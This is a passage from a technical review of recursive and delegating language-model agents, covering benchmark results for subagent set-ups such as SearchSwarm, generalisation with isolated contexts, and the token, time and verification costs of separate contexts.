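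The recursive agent answered 20 of 50 DeepDive questions correctly, and the single agent answered 12. If the two agents were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Even if the gap is real, it may not be due to recursion, because the single agent may have searched too little. On the questions both solved, the single agent took 5 steps and the recursive agent took 121. Gandhi and colleagues tested repeated attempts by the single agent on the other two benchmarks but not on DeepDive.

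Training for recursion also has little benefit on easy tasks. When the task was to find one relevant email in an inbox, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

### SearchSwarm

*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the information that parent and child agents exchange. A main agent can launch subagents, which have the same search tools but cannot delegate further. It must tell each one why the subtask matters, what is already known, what remains uncertain and which approaches have failed. The subagent returns a report that cites a web page for every important conclusion. The main agent can check those pages, and it alone decides which line of inquiry to follow.

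These instructions helped even without training. Lan and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 BrowseComp questions. It scored 47.7% with an ordinary search set-up, only 50.0% when they added a tool for launching subagents, and 57.7% when they also gave it the full instructions.

A smaller model, Tongyi DeepResearch, had the same instructions but never used the tool to launch a subagent. Lan and colleagues then trained it on examples of larger models delegating, keeping only runs that ended in a correct answer. In some of these runs, a strong main agent worked with weaker subagents, so that the examples would show the main agent carefully checking unreliable reports. After training, the model's BrowseComp score rose from 43.4% to 68.1%, though the leading models of 2026 score around 90%.

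About a third of that gain remained when the model could not delegate. With the subagent tool switched off, the trained model scored 52.0% on the 200-question sample, compared with 43.5% for the original. The delegating version also had far more context, since every subagent had a fresh window of 64,000 tokens.

MiroThinker-1.7-mini, another model of the same size, scored 67.9% by managing its context in other ways. The near tie is consistent with the theorem that one level of recursion has no fundamental advantage over a well-managed single context, but it does not test the theorem because the two models were also trained differently.

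The trained model learned to check its subagents' work. More than 70% of the main agent's tool calls on BrowseComp launched subagents. When it used the web itself, it mostly opened pages, often to verify a citation, instead of running new searches.

### Why isolation can help a model learn

In September 2026, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* examined whether separate contexts also change what a model learns. Its small networks evaluated nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, a network doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 6 (the last digit of 16) and adds 1 to get 7. One version learned from the full written calculation, and the other received only the active frame at each step.

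Both versions became almost perfect on new expressions like those in training, though the recursive one needed fewer examples. Their accuracy differed when the calculations were longer than any in training. The table gives accuracy (%) by length, as a multiple of the 595-token training limit.

| Length | Active frame only | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1–1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
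| 1.5–2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 3–5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| Over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

When the network was given the full calculation, its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing a digit. Yang, Li and colleagues, in *How Recursive Language Models Generalize*, attribute this to shortcuts that the network can learn from text outside the current subproblem. In one test, an intermediate result happened to match the final answer throughout training. When the two no longer matched, the network given the full calculation copied the intermediate result 92.7% of the time and was right 7.0% of the time. The network given one frame at a time was right 87.3% of the time.

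This gives some support for training agents with separate contexts, even when a shared transcript would fit in the window. However, the guarantee behind it does not extend to new kinds of subproblems, though it does cover subproblems that appeared in training when they occur inside a new or larger problem. It also assumes that each frame contains everything needed for a correct answer, which is always true of an arithmetic expression but may not be true of a subquestion in ordinary language.

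### What separate contexts cost

Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that briefing subagents was worth the extra tokens only when the subtask was clearly defined. With ordinary human-written instruction packages, loading the instructions into the main context worked at least as well as using subagents. Subagents did better with packages that stated exactly what information the subagent needed and what it should return.

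On TextCraft-Synth, whether the recursive agent costs less than the single agent depends on the discount for cached text. The recursive agent used a seventh as many tokens on hard tasks, but nearly all the single agent's tokens came from rereading its own history, which a provider can cache. Assuming perfect caching, the single agent processed about 1,000 new input tokens and wrote 26,000, while the recursive agent processed 188,000 and wrote 72,000.

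Siblings also miss one another's findings, because a child's short answer can leave out the same useful details as a short summary. A parent can include earlier findings in the next child's brief, as in SearchSwarm, but only if the earlier child reported them. Children that run at the same time cannot learn from one another.

Running subagents in parallel saves time only if their subquestions are independent. In TextCraft-Synth, 83.9% of subagents ran in parallel, and the recursive agent finished hard tasks 2.5 times as fast as the single agent. In DeepDive, most subquestions depended on an earlier answer, so only 1.6% of subagents ran in parallel, and the recursive agent took about 18 times as long as the single agent.

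The parent also has to judge answers without seeing the work behind them, and the same problem arises in training. For Oolong-Real and DeepDive, Gandhi and colleagues had no answer key for the subquestions, so they used GPT-5 mini to judge whether each child had succeeded. If GPT-5 mini consistently made the same mistake, the trained model could learn it. Lan and colleagues kept a subagent's work as a training example only if the main agent's final answer was right, but a main agent can reach the right answer despite a bad report from the subagent.

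The parent can use citations to check whether a page supports an answer, but not whether the child chose the right page. Every step in the wrong chain that ends at the Battle of Baltimore would pass this check.
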